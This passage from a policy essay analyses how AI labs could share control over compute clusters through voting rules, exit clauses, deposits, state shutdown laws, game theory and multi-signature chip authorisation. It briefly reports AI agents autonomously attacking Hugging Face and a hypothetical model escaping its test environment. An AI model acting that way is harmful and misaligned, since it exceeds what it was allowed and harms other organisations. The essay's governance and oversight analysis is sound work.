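FERC still regulates a utility that leaves its grid operator, and can review its rates and require it to treat competitors fairly. A lab that left a joint body would face far lighter oversight of its training runs. Contracts created PJM's operator, but those contracts had the backing of a statute and a regulator, which a body founded by AI developers alone would lack.

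Power lines also get much of their value from their connections to other lines, and nobody can move them to another region. An AI cluster needs electricity and a network connection, but not the clusters of rival labs. Lab A could leave the body with all 500,000 chips working as well as before, or rent capacity elsewhere for jobs the body had refused.

The stakes of each decision also differ. A grid operator gives frequent instructions, most of which probably do a utility little harm. A joint body might make only a few decisions a year about each lab's largest runs, and a lab could lose its position in the field if the body refused a single run. The good record of grid operators is therefore weak evidence that owners would obey a joint body when obeying would do them serious harm.

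### How voting rules distribute power

If the owners consent at entry, they also have to agree on who makes later decisions. An obvious method is to weight votes by compute. Labs A, B and C would have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a decision might need 51.

Lab A cannot pass a decision alone, but it can block any decision, because labs B and C have only 50 votes between them. Lab B has 50% more votes than lab C but no more power, because each of them needs lab A's votes to pass a decision and needs no one else's.

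The Banzhaf index puts numbers on this. It counts how often a member is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose if that member left it:

- A and B win with 80 votes, and both are critical.
- A and C win with 70 votes, and both are critical.
- A, B and C win with 100 votes, and only A is critical, since A could still win with either of the others.

Lab A is critical three times, and labs B and C once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A 60% of the power and B and C 20% each.

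| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Banzhaf shares of A, B and C | Chance of passing if each lab votes yes or no at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30 and 20 votes, 51 needed | A with B, A with C, or all three | 60%, 20%, 20% | 3 in 8 |
| 50, 30 and 20 votes, 71 needed | A with B, or all three | 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 in 8 |
| One vote per lab, two needed | Any two, or all three | One-third each | 4 in 8 |
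| Unanimity | Only all three | One-third each | 1 in 8 |

If the quota rose to 71, lab C's 20 votes could never change the outcome. Small changes in who counts as the holder of the chips can matter as much. If votes went to the lab using the chips and lab B rented 100,000 of lab A's, labs A, B and C would have 40, 40 and 20 votes. Any two labs could then reach a quota of 51, so all three would have equal power.

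One vote per lab and unanimity give the same Banzhaf shares, but they would work very differently. Under one vote per lab, labs B and C can bind lab A, which owns as many chips as B and C combined. Lab A might reasonably refuse to join on those terms. Unanimity protects every lab from being outvoted, but it makes decisions rare.

The effect of a rare decision depends on what happens if the vote fails. If a large run needs approval, unanimity lets any lab block a rival's run. If a run can go ahead until the body orders a halt, unanimity lets the lab under suspicion veto the order. With weighted votes and a quota of 51, the other labs could not halt lab A without its agreement.

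If each lab were barred from voting on its own runs, and the others decided by a simple majority of weighted votes, lab B would decide alone on lab A's runs because its 30 votes outnumber lab C's 20. Lab A would decide alone on everyone else's. With one vote per lab, the two remaining labs could deadlock. PJM avoided this kind of problem by giving its board's votes to people independent of the utilities, which seems a better model for decisions about a single lab's jobs. Labs could still vote on general rules.

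The Banzhaf index also doesn't account for a member's threat to leave, which worried FERC. The body would lose half the compute it oversees if lab A left, compared with only a fifth if lab C left. Lab A might therefore often get its way even with one vote in three.

### Whether consent fails when it matters most

There is a simple argument that no body based on consent can do the job that worries people most:

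1. The body binds only owners who agree.
2. An owner withdraws its agreement when a decision costs it most.
3. The dangerous moments are the ones when a decision costs most.
4. So the body loses its authority at the dangerous moments.

The first premise holds for a developer that owns its chips and never joins. But an owner that has joined can use contracts to require its future tenants to follow the body's decisions, and a tenant that needs the chips may accept.

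The third premise is often true, because an ability such as designing its own successor can make a model both valuable and dangerous. But at some dangerous moments the owner wants to stop anyway. If a model escapes its test environment and attacks other companies, continuing the job may be worse for the developer than halting it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. In such a case, the body would mostly be telling the owner to do what is already in the owner's interest.

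The second premise depends on how the owners write the exit clause. Roughly, an owner will stay as long as obeying would hurt it less than leaving and losing the remaining benefits of membership. Whatever those benefits are, the owners can write the clause to make leaving slower, more expensive or impossible.

Notice periods work best when the body must respond to an unexpected problem. If the body orders lab A to halt a run on Monday and the notice period is 90 days, lab A must obey for 90 days even if it resigns that afternoon. That may be enough time to investigate a dangerous model. Notice periods are much less useful for controlling the pace of development over several years. A lab that plans a large run six months ahead can resign at once and be free of the body's authority three months before it needs the chips. The owners could partly close this gap by agreeing that the body's refusal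 of a run stays in force after a lab leaves, for example for a year.

Another option is to let a neutral party stop an exit that would harm the public, as the New England clause does. AI developers could appoint a panel for this by contract. But if a lab ignored the panel's ruling, the others would have to ask a court to enforce it, and the run might be finished by then.

**Exit penalties** require a lab to pay if it leaves. They can be hard to collect, since the departing lab can dispute the bill. US courts also generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is meant to punish a breach and far exceeds any reasonable estimate of the loss. The loss from a lab leaving a safety arrangement would be very hard to estimate.

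**Deposits** make collection easier because a third party already holds the money. Suppose the body's costliest likely decision would idle a lab's whole cluster for 90 days. At the 2023 rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, that time would be worth about $2.4 billion for lab C and $6 billion for lab A. The direct loss would again be smaller, but these figures leave out the value of getting ahead of rivals, which could be much larger. A forfeited deposit should not go to the remaining labs, because labs A and B could then profit by making decisions harsh enough to drive lab C out.

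Sums like these are plausible for this industry. Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon shows that a developer will accept a huge, nearly irrevocable obligation in exchange for compute, but it doesn't show that a developer would accept one in exchange for limits on its rivals.

**Irrevocable delegation** removes an owner's right to leave. The court in the PJM case accepted that utilities could give up some statutory rights by contract, so permanently transferring certain decisions has some basis in law. But an owner that still controls its machines can break the contract and run a job the joint body has forbidden, unless the body also has a technical means of stopping it. An owner could also build a new cluster that the agreement does not cover. And no owner could leave if the body turned out to be incompetent or its members used it against one another.

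A more sensible design would make only part of the delegation irrevocable. For example, owners might agree that for five years they can't resist an emergency halt, but keep the right to withdraw the rest of the delegation on 90 days' notice. They would probably accept this more easily than a permanent cap, because a halt ends when the emergency does.

An exit clause can keep an owner in the joint body through a short emergency and through decisions that cost the owner less than its deposit, so the argument that consent must fail goes too far. But it is convincing for limits on frontier training that last for years. A lab has time to plan its exit from those limits, and any deposit it would agree to pay is probably smaller than the value it might see in a decisive lead.

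### How law can replace consent

A legislature can impose a duty on every developer, forbid owners from leaving a joint body, or give legal force to an industry body's rules, as US law does for the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA. The US government has already overridden a developer's wishes. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government placed two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, and the company responded by announcing that it would cut off every customer's access to them. That order concerned access to finished models and gave nobody control over Anthropic's clusters.

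California is considering powers that would come closer to covering compute clusters. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations his administration had prepared with four outside experts. These are separate from the laws he signed in September, which are much weaker.

| Subject | Enacted | Proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | SB 813 sets up a system for designating verifiers, which developers may choose to use | Developers must undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment |
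| Safety standards | SB 813 has the state consult on standards and create criteria for verifiers | The state sets baseline standards that developers must meet |
| Incident reports | SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | 48 hours for critical incidents, keeping 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |
| Shutdown | No state power to order an immediate shutdown of this kind | Officials can order one in an emergency |
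| AI that designs AI | No power to cap it in SB 813 | The state can cap it, and developers must disclose the compute they use for it |

SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the requirements for these organisations. It does not require developers to hire one as a condition of developing or operating a model in the state. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

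A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and will help identify standards. The law does not give these companies any authority over one another's chips.

The November recommendations would let officials order a model halted without its developer's consent. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they could do so if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. The developer would have to obey at once but could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed.

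This would change the answers to all three questions about authority. A developer could not resign on receiving the order, the legislature would write the rules, and a court would settle any dispute after the shutdown had begun. The developer would still have the first chance to contain a system that had gone wrong. CalMatters reports that the state would step in if the company refused.

The containment plans would affect clusters directly. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to prepare the plans with their cloud suppliers, and that the plans would include stopping training runs and disabling autonomous agents. Outside specialists would test the plans regularly. Involving the suppliers makes sense because a developer may be unable or unwilling to stop its own job. The state's report acknowledges that a model already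 running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

It is also unclear how far a California order would reach. Colossus 1 is in Tennessee, so California might have to act against the developer that uses it instead of the site's operator. The state can use only the powers its legislature grants, much as FERC could use only those Congress had given it, so the recommendations bind nobody until legislators enact them.

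Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress, where the shape of any AI law is still uncertain (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

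The final laws may be weaker than the recommendations. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Another Assembly analysis says an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, but the enacted law has no such commission.

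## Why owners join, hold out or leave

Unless a legislature compels them, developers will join a governance body only if they expect to gain from it. They will then follow its decisions only while cheating or leaving looks worse. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that will be true. It also explains why developers may fail to cooperate even when cooperation would make them all better off.

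### When keeping to a limit pays

Suppose that labs A, B and C agree to cap their training runs, and that each lab decides every month whether to comply. Because they face the same choice over and over, this is a repeated game. From one lab's point of view, it depends on five quantities:

- R is the lab's monthly payoff when everyone complies.
- T is its monthly payoff while it cheats and the others have not noticed.
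- P is its monthly payoff after cooperation has collapsed and everyone races.
- k is the number of months the others take to discover cheating.
- d, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 next month is worth to the lab today. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the lab is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Assume that once the others discover cheating, they never cooperate again. A lab that always complies gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A lab that cheats gets T for k months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

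- R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ
- which rearranges to dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

T − R is what cheating adds to the lab's payoff each month, and T − P is how far the payoff drops when the others find out. With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is 4/8, or 0.5. If detection takes one month, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes six, d⁶ must be at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.89. If T is 100, the fraction rises to 94/98, or about 0.96.

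| Payoff from cheating (T) | Months to detect (k) | Lowest d at which the lab complies | What $1 a year from now must be worth to the lab today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | Almost nothing |
| 10 | 6 | 0.89 | 25 cents |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 61 cents |
| 100 | 6 | 0.99 | 92 cents |

A company that wants an 8% annual return values a dollar a year from now at about 93 cents, so it would only just comply in the last case. If it also saw a 5% chance that the agreement would end within the year for some other reason, that value would fall to 88 cents and the company would cheat. If cheating were detected in one month, the same company would comfortably comply. Fast detection therefore matters most when the prize is large.

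A T of 100 represents something like a decisive lead, one so large that rivals cannot recover. The condition understates this danger because it assumes that the cheater's advantage ends on discovery. If T is only 10 but the cheater's lead lasts, so that it still earns 7 a month after the others start racing, the fraction becomes 4/3, which is higher than any possible discount factor. A lab that expects to keep such a lead after being caught has no reason to comply, however patient it is.

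The model also leaves out factors that would change a real lab's choice, such as uncertainty about who has cheated. If a single accusation ended all cooperation, a test that misjudged 5% of jobs would soon wreck the agreement. The labs could investigate first and impose milder penalties, but that would deter cheating less, so they would need to be more patient or detect cheating faster.

Labs cooperate more readily if they expect racing to cause accidents that harm everyone. If that risk reduced each lab's payoff from racing by 10 a month on average, P would fall from 2 to −8. With one-month detection, the required d would fall from 0.5 to about 0.22. A lab that valued safety for its own sake would also gain less from cheating, and if T fell below R it would comply at any discount factor. But labs disagree about how large the risks are, and a lab that thinks they are small will still base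 its decision on the original numbers.

### Why some owners stay outside

The threat to race also has to be believable. If lab C cheats, labs A and B punish it by racing, which cuts their own monthly payoff from 6 to 2. They would do better to forgive lab C and start cooperating again, and lab C may expect them to.

Countries that share a fishery or the climate have the same problem. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce, so they have to rest on the countries' own interests. In one of his two models, a repeated game, countries cannot rely on punishments that they would all rather negotiate away. He uses the other to work out how many countries sign, on what terms, and what the rest do. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little more than no cooperation would. Barrett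 explains that each country does better still if the others restrain themselves and it does not.

A simple example (not Barrett's) shows how this limits membership. Suppose there are ten identical labs. A lab that restrains itself loses 4 but reduces risk by an amount worth 1.5 to every lab, including itself. If two labs restrained themselves, each would gain 3 and lose 4, so neither would do it. If three did, each would gain 4.5 and lose 4, for a net gain of 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop as well and the leaver would lose that net gain, so all three stay.

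If three of the ten labs have joined, a fourth already gets a benefit of 4.5 without paying. Joining would raise its benefit to 6, but it would have to pay 4, leaving it with 2, so it stays out. Together the ten labs gain 33 after payments, compared with 110 if all of them joined.

Frontier AI has few developers, which can make full membership easier to reach. With only three labs and the same payoffs, all three would join. But suppose each lab's restraint were worth 3 to every lab instead of 1.5. Two labs would then be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the third would get 6 by staying out but only 5 by joining. People who want joint restraint usually argue that it would be very valuable, but in this example the higher value gives one lab a reason to stay out.

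A holdout is an owner that stays outside, or delays joining, to gain from the others' restraint or to win better terms. The example covers only free riders, the owners that want to gain from the others' restraint. The oil industry has decades of records on separate owners trying to put their property under common control, and there, owners bargaining for better terms have caused more trouble than free riders.

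### Oil fields with many owners

An oil reservoir often lies under land that belongs to many people, who lease drilling rights to different firms. Under the US "rule of capture", oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil moves underground, so each firm has a reason to drill quickly and drain its neighbours' oil. The firms drill too many wells, and the underground pressure that pushes the oil up falls too early, leaving much of it trapped.

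The remedy is unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all owners share the net revenue. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a 1957 estimate that fully unitised fields yielded 44% of their original oil, compared with 39% for partly unitised fields. Partial agreements were also expensive. On the Slaughter field in Texas, firms could agree only on 28 separate units and areas, and they spent about $156 million on 427 wells along the boundaries just to stop oil from moving between them.

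Even so, firms often failed to agree. Libecap and Wiggins compiled the share of each state's oil that came from units covering a whole field:

| State | How firms formed a unit | 1948 | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Usually before anyone had found oil, by majority rule | 58% | 55% | 70% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development; from 1951, 63% of operators by acreage could bind the rest | 9% | 25% | 30% | 38% |
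| Texas | After development, by unanimous agreement | 0% | 4% | 16% | 20% |

Their main explanation is that firms have unequal information about the leases. Before drilling, nobody knows which leases are good, so firms readily accept a simple split by acreage. After drilling, each firm knows more about its own lease than its rivals do, and has reason to exaggerate its value. The split is also permanent, because once one firm runs the field, nobody can tell whose lease the oil came from. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory study of bargaining, also links imperfect information to the failure of such contracts.

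Small firms with very productive leases were the most likely to hold out. A large firm that got a poor deal on one lease would usually gain on its others, but a small firm had nothing to offset the loss. State rules also let small leaseholders drill more wells per acre, an advantage they would lose by joining a unit.

Oklahoma law lets a large enough majority of owners bind the rest. The state set the required consent at 85% in 1945 and lowered it to 63% in 1951. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, Libecap and Wiggins found that 134 units had gone ahead without everyone's approval. If the law had required unanimity, a single refusal could have kept each of these units from covering its whole field. Texas never passed such a law, and at least 16 of the 21 Texas fields that a trade journal described between 1950 and 1970 had split into smaller units.

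After allowing for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that Oklahoma's rules raised its unitised share above Texas's by 14 percentage points in 1975 and by 37 on average. The average is hard to rely on because the actual gap between the two states never exceeded 24 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Texas also started from zero partly because its antitrust laws had effectively made unitisation illegal until 1949. The estimate for Wyoming, 59 points above Texas in 1975, is close to the actual gap of 62.

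Other researchers doubt that holdouts explain everything. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* points to differences in land ownership between Texas and Oklahoma. *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* (Mohan and Goorha, 2011) argues that unitisation does not always increase the total gain, because its contracts are incomplete, and that firms may have good reason to be reluctant. Similarly, an AI developer could refuse to join a joint body because it expected the body to be badly run.

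The most useful lesson for AI is probably about when to make agreements. The labs would find it easier to agree on limits for a kind of training that none of them can do yet than on limits that would stop one lab's current project. Each lab already knows roughly whether it is ahead and has private knowledge of its next model, so the labs are past the stage at which the Wyoming firms agreed. Bargaining is also harder for labs because they cannot easily divide a reduction in risk to compensate the member that gives up most, whereas oil firms could share extra revenue.

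The small firms that refused private agreements also lobbied against laws that would have bound them, and they succeeded where they were numerous, as in Texas. Developers that reject a joint body may likewise lobby against any law that would force them to join.

### Which developers want to slow down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over huge numbers of computers on the internet.

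Amodei's plan has three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because current models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

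OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Business Standard reported that his company had already said in July that AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In July he had proposed a US-backed standards body, possibly modelled on FINRA.

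Elon Musk also wrote that Amodei was right. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would not change SpaceXAI's training runs. Neither his posts nor Altman's commit a company to letting rivals vote on its use of compute.

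Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for a coordinated approach within days. He argued that every lab already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace, and faces "significant liability" if they cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, without calling for everyone else to do the same first.

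Meta's delay is fair evidence that a company can be careful alone, but it involved the release of one product, and Meta gave up less than it would by falling behind in frontier training. Liability is a weaker argument because a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harms much larger than that.

Zuckerberg also wrote that labs should commit most of their compute to serving people instead of racing to build systems that improve themselves. This is close to the Institute for Progress's idea of moving compute from automated research to customers. On this point, he seems to disagree with supporters of pacing more about whether anyone else should have a say in how labs use their clusters than about the use itself.

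Nvidia's Jensen Huang also objects to regulation. According to ETV Bharat, he sees safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and thinks regulation could slow innovation. Engineers will have to do much of the work, but competition may not leave them enough time to do it. Nvidia may also have a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since it sells the chips that might be left idle.

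The supporters have commercial interests too. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that froze the labs' positions would benefit the leader most. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

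In October, Meta released two models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, describes a "weakest link" argument that a slowdown Meta ignores may amount to no slowdown. This is true if the other labs race whenever one does, or if the main danger is an accident that any single lab could cause. Otherwise, a partial slowdown can still help, as in the ten-lab example, where three labs restrain themselves, seven do not, and everyone is somewhat safer.

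Amodei has since proposed a law, which would bind Meta whether or not it agreed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists the law's five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

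### The objection from China

Many opponents of a slowdown say it would give China the lead. President Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. In terms of the ten-lab example, Chinese developers would be free riders, and the American labs might lose more than profits by holding back.

One reply is that American labs are far enough ahead to join such a body without losing their lead. Anthropic claims that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, and Amodei wants to preserve that lead with export controls on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

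However, slowing down gives the leading labs only as much extra time as their lead before rivals catch up. Suppose American labs are a year ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The Chinese labs catch up after two years, in which the Americans have made one year's progress, so the Americans have gained one extra year. The gain would be the same at any other reduced speed. To get Amodei's "year or two" without losing first place, American labs would need a lead of a year or two.

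Leading developers could gain more time if their slowdown also slowed their followers. The essay *America First* suggests that it might, since developers of open models elsewhere may depend partly on American progress, though it calls this speculation. If Chinese labs dropped to three-quarters speed, they would need four years to catch up instead of two.

Another reply is to include China. Nolan mentions experts who favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with limits on both sides and checks on compliance. The US and Chinese governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. An agreement on the pace of AI development looks much further off. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's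 AI development. Export controls make that charge somewhat plausible. They protect the lead that would let US developers slow down without falling behind, but they also make China less likely to trust the people proposing a slowdown.

Finally, some people doubt the motives behind the objection. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have used the Chinese threat in lobbying, including against safety regulation. The executives may still be right about the threat. The objection is strong against a long slowdown by American labs alone, but weaker against a short one or against measures that take little time, such as outside evaluators.

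### What could bring the others in

Rewards for joining may not be enough. The federal government gave longer leases to oil firms that unitised and let them exceed the usual limit on acreage. Libecap and Wiggins found that negotiations still often broke down on older fields, where firms already knew what their leases were worth. Incentives will probably work better on undecided developers than on one like Meta, whose chief executive objects in principle.

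**Threatened regulation** can make a voluntary body look like the milder option, but only if the threat is credible. Trump's dismissal of Amodei's warnings made the threat of federal regulation less credible. California's proposals for mandatory testing and emergency shutdowns are a more serious threat, if legislators adopt them. Even then, a developer might prefer to lobby against the law, as the small Texas oil firms did.

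**Insurance** could turn Zuckerberg's point about liability into a reason to join. If a joint body's inspections made accidents rarer, insurers could charge its members less. But insurers would need enough past claims to estimate how much the inspections reduce risk, and there are none for the worst AI accidents. An insurer also pays only up to the policy's limit, so its premiums would not reflect the full harm of a catastrophe.

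**Customers** can refuse to buy from developers that stay outside a joint body. Amodei writes that competitors adopt a safety practice more readily when recruits, and sometimes customers, choose Anthropic because of it. He is describing his own company, and a firm can copy such practices without giving rivals any control. Consumers seem to care more about the product. Meta's Muse assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store while Meta was rejecting coordination.

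**Investors** give owners reasons both to join and to hold out. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, thinks that buyers of Anthropic's shares are partly paying for its reputation for safety. Forlini reports that Wall Street is optimistic about Meta's revenue from Muse and that Meta has to justify $145 billion of planned capital spending in 2026. A cap that left new clusters idle would make that spending harder to justify. Investors would probably accept a cap more readily if it bound Meta's competitors too.

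**Access to chips** is the strongest inducement, because no developer can do without them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions might do this, but Barrett warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A refusal by chip suppliers to serve outsiders would raise the same doubts, because the suppliers would lose large customers and Nvidia opposes even regulation. Cloud companies could put more pressure on a developer that rents, like Anthropic, than on Meta, which can afford its own data centres. So this inducement would work best on a company that already supports pacing, unless a government ordered suppliers to apply it to everyone.

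**Staff pressure** is harder for companies to ignore, since they compete for a small number of researchers. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and TheWrap reports that a series of such departures has prompted lawmakers to act. But Zuckerberg rejected coordination seven weeks after Meta's own AI chief scientist signed the July statement on pacing. Staff would have more influence if they were prepared to leave over the issue, but there is little sign so far that many at Meta are.

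## Technical means of sharing control over a cluster

Deposits and exit clauses can penalize an owner for running a forbidden job, but they can't prevent it. Technical controls could stop the job from starting, or quickly reveal that it is not the job the owner described. Quick detection matters because a lab has much less reason to cheat if it expects its rivals to notice within a month than if it expects them to take six months.

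### How key holders approve a job

The most direct control is multi-party authorisation, in which a job runs only if a set number of key holders approve it. Each key holder has a private key, which is a secret number for making digital signatures. It also publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check a signature but nobody can forge one. Approval would work like this:

1. The lab describes the job, including its code, the number of chips, the most computation it may use and the date it must end. Software condenses the description and the code into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters either of them.
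2. Each key holder reviews the description and, if it agrees, signs the hash.
3. A controller at the cluster checks the signatures against the public keys. It also checks that the code waiting to run matches the hash.
4. If there are enough valid signatures, the controller starts the job. When the permission runs out, the controller stops the job unless the key holders have signed again.

The controller could be built into the site's software or into the chips. Software is easier to install, but the owner's administrators could change it. Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the chips start work only if all parties have signed. They call this speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

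*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. It rates multi-party authorisation as speculative. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no prototype, and basic questions were still open, such as who should hold the keys and what happens if a key holder doesn't respond. The idea is still popular with treaty designers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would require an authority's approval before training.

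### Expiring permissions and stop orders

A joint body could let jobs run until it orders them to stop. However, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block a stop signal. If jobs instead need a permission that expires unless the body renews it, an owner that blocks messages also blocks the renewal, and the jobs stop.

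If the joint body cannot act, a stop-order system lets jobs keep running, while expiring permissions can halt them. Suppose lab C loses its connection to the joint body for a day. If its job runs until ordered to stop, it will use another 7% of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap at 40% utilisation. If the job needs a renewal that day, all 200,000 chips may stand idle, at a cost of about $27 million at the 2023 rental price. If the key holders disagree for 90 days, the run could reach six times the cap under stop orders, or the idle chip time could cost about $2.4 billion under expiring permissions.

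Expiry is probably the better choice for large training runs, since a lab can resume them from a saved copy. It is riskier for models that serve customers, because a missed renewal could cut off people who depend on them.

A weekly permission would let lab C complete nearly half of a capped run before it had to ask again. The permission could also expire after a set amount of computation. In one chip design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each have an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. If the key holders approved 10²⁵ FLOP at a time, lab C would need new signatures about every 35 hours. Expiry could slow the chips rather than stop them completely. Ansari cites a scheme in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

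### Three signatures out of five

Suppose that labs A, B and C each hold a key, a government (G) holds a fourth, and neutral technical staff (T) hold a fifth. Any three can approve a job. Any three refusals block it, because only two possible signatures remain. There are ten ways to choose three signers:

| Signers | Number of trios | Which trios |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 1 | ABC |
| Two labs and one outsider | 6 | ABG, ABT, ACG, ACT, BCG, BCT |
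| One lab and both outsiders | 3 | AGT, BGT, CGT |

A, B and C form the only trio with no outsider. That trio could still matter most, because the labs could agree to approve all of one another's runs and never need approval from G or T.

The body could close this gap by requiring at least one of the three signatures to come from G or T. The three labs would then need a fourth signature to approve a job, but any other three members could still approve one. G and T would also be able to block any job if both refused to sign, though neither could block one alone. On the Banzhaf index, the rule would raise each outsider's share of the power from 20% to about 24% and lower each lab's from 20% to about 17%. If the body required both outside signatures, G and T would each have a veto.

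The scheme also gives a lab some protection from its rivals. Lab A will sign for its own run, so it needs two of the other four signatures. Labs B and C can't block the run unless G or T also refuses.

Requiring only three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns less likely. Suppose each key holder is unable to sign 5% of the time, independently of the others. If all five had to sign, a lab could get the signatures it needed only 77% of the time. If any three were enough, that would rise to 99.9%, or 99.7% with the outside-signature rule. A thief would also have to steal three keys to forge an approval. But these benefits depend on the five key holders being independent. If the labs hired and paid the technical staff, T might in practice be a fourth vote for the labs.

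### From shared passwords to guarded chips

Critch and Krueger (2020) called this kind of arrangement "shareable execution control" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They imagined an Alpha Institute that worries about the risks a Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology and gets similar control over Beta's use in return. The paper's simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords.

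Critch and Krueger also worried that hackers might defeat a purely cryptographic lock, so they considered physically dividing the system among its controllers. They cite a form of shared model governance, published by Martic and colleagues in 2018, that splits a trained model into parts so that each party holds one and nobody can run the whole model alone. A party could try to retrain the parts it lacks, so the protection depends on training being very expensive, which is the case Martic and colleagues had in mind. Splitting the model also gives every party a veto, and Critch and Krueger warn that frequent shutdowns could make a shared system useless. For a joint body, the main drawback is that splitting a finished model doesn't control what else the owner runs on its cluster.

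Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put the control next to the chip. David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, developed the original concept, and the group published an interim report in August 2024 and a fuller one in 2025. The design has two main parts:

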